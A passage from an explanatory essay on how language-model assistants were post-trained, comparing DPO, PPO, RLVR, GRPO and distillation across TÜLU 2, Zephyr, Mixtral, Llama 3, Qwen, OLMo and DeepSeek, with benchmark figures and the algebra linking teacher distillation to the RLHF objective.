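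TÜLU 2 with DPO started from the same pretrained model as the largest Llama 2-Chat, so this comparison is fairer than Zephyr's. The two were almost level on AlpacaEval, where TÜLU 2 scored 95.1% and Llama 2-Chat 94.5%. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, TÜLU 2 led by 71.5% to 59.0%. But TÜLU 2's training examples included worked solutions to GSM8K's training problems, so the lead reflects the data at least as much as the algorithm. A university and non-profit team was able to match Meta's assistant on these tests without Meta's 1.4 million human comparisons, a reward model or PPO.

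### Mixtral and Llama 3

These were research models, but companies also adopted DPO for their main releases. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that Mistral, a French company, trained the assistant version of its model with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, then DPO on paired feedback. It does not identify who or what supplied the feedback.

Its reported ratings come from volunteers' votes on Chatbot Arena, so they avoid GPT-4's bias as a judge. A model that leads another by $\Delta$ points should win a share of votes equal to

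$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

On 22 December 2023, Mixtral was rated 1121, TÜLU 2 with DPO 1110 and Llama 2-Chat 1077. These ratings imply that Mixtral would win about 56% of votes against Llama 2-Chat, and TÜLU 2 about 55%. Mixtral was level with the best version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated 1117. GPT-4-Turbo was rated 1243, so it would be expected to win about two-thirds of votes against Mixtral. An assistant trained with DPO could therefore compete with a good commercial product, but not yet with the best one. The ratings don't show how much of that gap came from pretraining.

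Meta's next model, Llama 3, provides the most direct evidence from a large developer. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained a reward model, used it to select among sampled responses, fine-tuned on the selected ones and then ran DPO. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. The paper gives no scores for the PPO runs, so outsiders cannot judge how well Meta tuned them, and in the 2024 tests on TÜLU 2, the two methods hardly differed on instruction following. But inexperience and lack of hardware do not explain Meta's choice of DPO, since it had already run PPO on Llama 2 and had the machines to run it again.

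Llama 3 is evidence only against the need for PPO. Meta used DPO instead, but it kept the reward model and repeated the process in rounds, with most of the preference data for each round coming from the best models of earlier rounds. DPO therefore trained on responses fairly close to the policy's own, which the online experiments suggest is important. Meta also changed the DPO loss to keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

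### What each part cost

The table lists what each part of the recipe required, what could replace it by the end of 2023, and which developers left it out.

| Part of the recipe | Cost | Substitute by the end of 2023 | Developers who did without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable pretrained model | 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3; 135,000 GPU-hours for LLaMA 13B | Free weights from Meta or Mistral | None, though Alpaca, Vicuna, Zephyr and TÜLU 2 used someone else's |
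| Real users' prompts | A product with customers | Model-written prompts, or conversations that users had shared | Alpaca; Anthropic for most of its PPO prompts |
| Human demonstrations | Contractors' answers to 12,725 prompts | Another model's answers, at under $500 for 52,000 | Alpaca, Vicuna, Zephyr |
| Human preference labels | Rankings for 33,207 prompts; about $3,000 for 10,000 pairs in *AlpacaFarm* | Ratings by GPT-4 | Zephyr, TÜLU 2; Alpaca, Vicuna and LIMA used no ranked pairs at all |
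| Reward model | About ten hours' training at 13 billion parameters in the 2024 tests on TÜLU 2 | DPO | Zephyr, TÜLU 2, Mixtral |
| PPO | 60 petaflop/s-days at 175 billion parameters; four models in memory | DPO or training on selected samples | All of these except Anthropic; also Llama 3 and the first four versions of Llama 2-Chat |

Every developer used a capable pretrained model. Some form of demonstration was almost as necessary, since even URIAL, which involved no fine-tuning, put three example exchanges in its prompt. Developers could leave out all the other parts of the recipe.

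The prices are partly misleading because many of the substitutes came from OpenAI. Alpaca got cheap demonstrations from text-davinci-003 and Zephyr got cheap labels from GPT-4, both of which OpenAI had already built. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it could have replaced PPO with best-of-*n*, REINFORCE or repeated fine-tuning on selected samples, but it could not have taken Zephyr's route because it had no stronger assistant to copy.

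### Reinforcement learning with other rewards

Reinforcement learning returned to open recipes in 2024, usually without the full PPO algorithm. For Qwen2, Alibaba first ran DPO on a fixed dataset. It then generated several responses to each prompt with the current policy, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran another round of DPO on those pairs. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) classifies both steps as RLHF, though neither uses a policy gradient.

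DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, chose GRPO, which drops PPO's value function. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out that the value function is typically as large as the policy, so removing it saves a lot of memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that a language model usually receives its reward only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value function to predict reward partway through a response. DeepSeek's choice is evidence that large developers could drop the value function and still want online reinforcement learning.

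The larger change was in the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, set out a sequence that later open models reused: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule that checks the answer. RLVR specifies the source of the reward but not the algorithm, so a developer can run it with PPO, GRPO or something simpler.

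The institute's own OLMo 2 models used preference data to shape the general assistant, then reinforcement learning to improve particular skills. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), DPO raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average over ten tests from 56.6 after SFT to 62.0. Much of that gain came from judged or instruction-following tests, one of which rose from 11.5 to 38.3. The team then applied RLVR to the best DPO models, using mathematics problems and prompts with constraints that a program can check. When one round left room for improvement, the team ran two more on mathematics alone.

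By December 2025 this division had become less strict. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains from each of the three stages and extends the last one from mathematics and precise instructions to code and general chat, including prompts whose answers no program can verify. It also says that DPO extends the model's reasoning beyond what SFT can provide and prepares it for reinforcement learning, so DPO now preceded reinforcement learning instead of replacing it. Alibaba also divides the final stage of its image-and-text model into reinforcement learning for reasoning and general reinforcement learning, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). General reinforcement learning is much closer to InstructGPT's third stage than reinforcement learning with a mathematics checker is.

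Developers don't always run these stages on every model. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the flagship models go through the full four-stage process. The smaller ones learn to match the large models' next-token probabilities, which takes a tenth of the GPU-hours that the four stages would.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version of this in which even the final large model is a student. DeepSeek trains separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each expert goes through SFT and then GRPO, with reward models suited to its area. A single model then learns from all the experts by on-policy distillation. The student $\pi_S$ writes its own responses, and training reduces its KL divergence from a teacher $\pi_T$:

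$$\text{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=E_{y\sim\pi_S}\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the student is four times as likely as the teacher to write a response, that response contributes $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and the student learns to write it less often. No reward model scores the student's responses at this stage, but its teachers were all trained using reward models.

### What the copies inherited

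Distillation complicates any argument from the models that skipped PPO. A student can acquire the results of its teacher's reinforcement learning without doing any itself, and the algebra behind DPO shows how complete the transfer could be. Suppose the teacher has reached the best policy for the objective that PPO pursues, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ divided by $Z(x)$. Substituting this for $\pi_T$ gives

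$$\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\beta\log Z(x)-\Big(E_{y\sim\pi_S}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the student, and the bracket is the RLHF objective. Bringing the student closer to the teacher is therefore the same as training it on the teacher's reward, even though the student's developer never sees the reward model. Alpaca was trained to imitate a teacher's answers, which minimizes the divergence in the other direction, but a perfect fit would give the same policy.

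In practice, imitating a preference-trained model doesn't capture all the benefit of that training, at least with tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. The demonstrations in *AlpacaFarm* came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, yet adding a PPO stage still raised the win rate by about 11 points. Zephyr was first trained to imitate GPT-3.5-Turbo, and DPO then improved its MT-Bench score.

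Developers did find clear traces of the teacher models. When the Zephyr team trained on the full set of GPT-3.5-Turbo dialogues, their model would begin an answer to "How do I clean my car?" with "I don't have personal experiences", so they filtered such phrases out of the data. For TÜLU 2, Ivison and colleagues removed examples that named other assistants and added 140 handwritten ones so that the model would correctly state its own name and developer.

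Models trained on ChatGPT's outputs also copied its caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models' outputs became less toxic as the amount of ChatGPT data grew, because the models learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), the first TÜLU paper, allows a comparison with human-written data. On a test that tries to elicit toxic statements about groups of people, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA produced them 85.7% of the time. Fine-tuning on human-written examples reduced this to 34.5%, and fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations reduced it to 0.1%. ChatGPT's own rate was 27.7%, so the model trained on ShareGPT was more cautious than ChatGPT on this test.

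None of this shows that the inherited behaviour came from PPO. OpenAI's demonstrations could also have taught ChatGPT to decline, and a conversational format may discourage toxic continuations. None of these papers includes a direct test, which would involve training the same student on two sets of answers, one from a teacher after SFT alone and one from the same teacher after PPO.

Preference labels offer another route, because DPO on GPT-4's ratings fits the student's implicit reward to preferences that OpenAI shaped partly through its own preference training. Zephyr may have picked up some of GPT-4's politeness this way. When a user asked to be roasted, the SFT version mocked the user's cooking and taste in music, while the DPO version offered "constructive criticism" on time management. This is a single example, and the DPO version still wrote a scam text message on request, though it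 added a disclaimer. Tunstall and colleagues say they did not train for safety.

This objection applies less to Llama 3 than to Alpaca, Vicuna, Zephyr or TÜLU 2, because Meta collected preference data on its own models' responses and could compare DPO with PPO directly. Llama 3 is the best evidence from a developer's own report that a leading assistant did not need PPO. The other four show that developers could build a usable assistant without PPO once other companies had built assistants to learn from. Their developers rarely had a PPO version of the same model for comparison, so their results cannot show that PPO would have added nothing.

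The developers of the strongest closed assistants have published too little about their training for us to tell from those systems whether PPO was essential. LMSYS complained in 2023 that the details of ChatGPT's training were unclear, and guessing how a model was trained from its behaviour is risky, as the mistake about text-davinci-002 showed.
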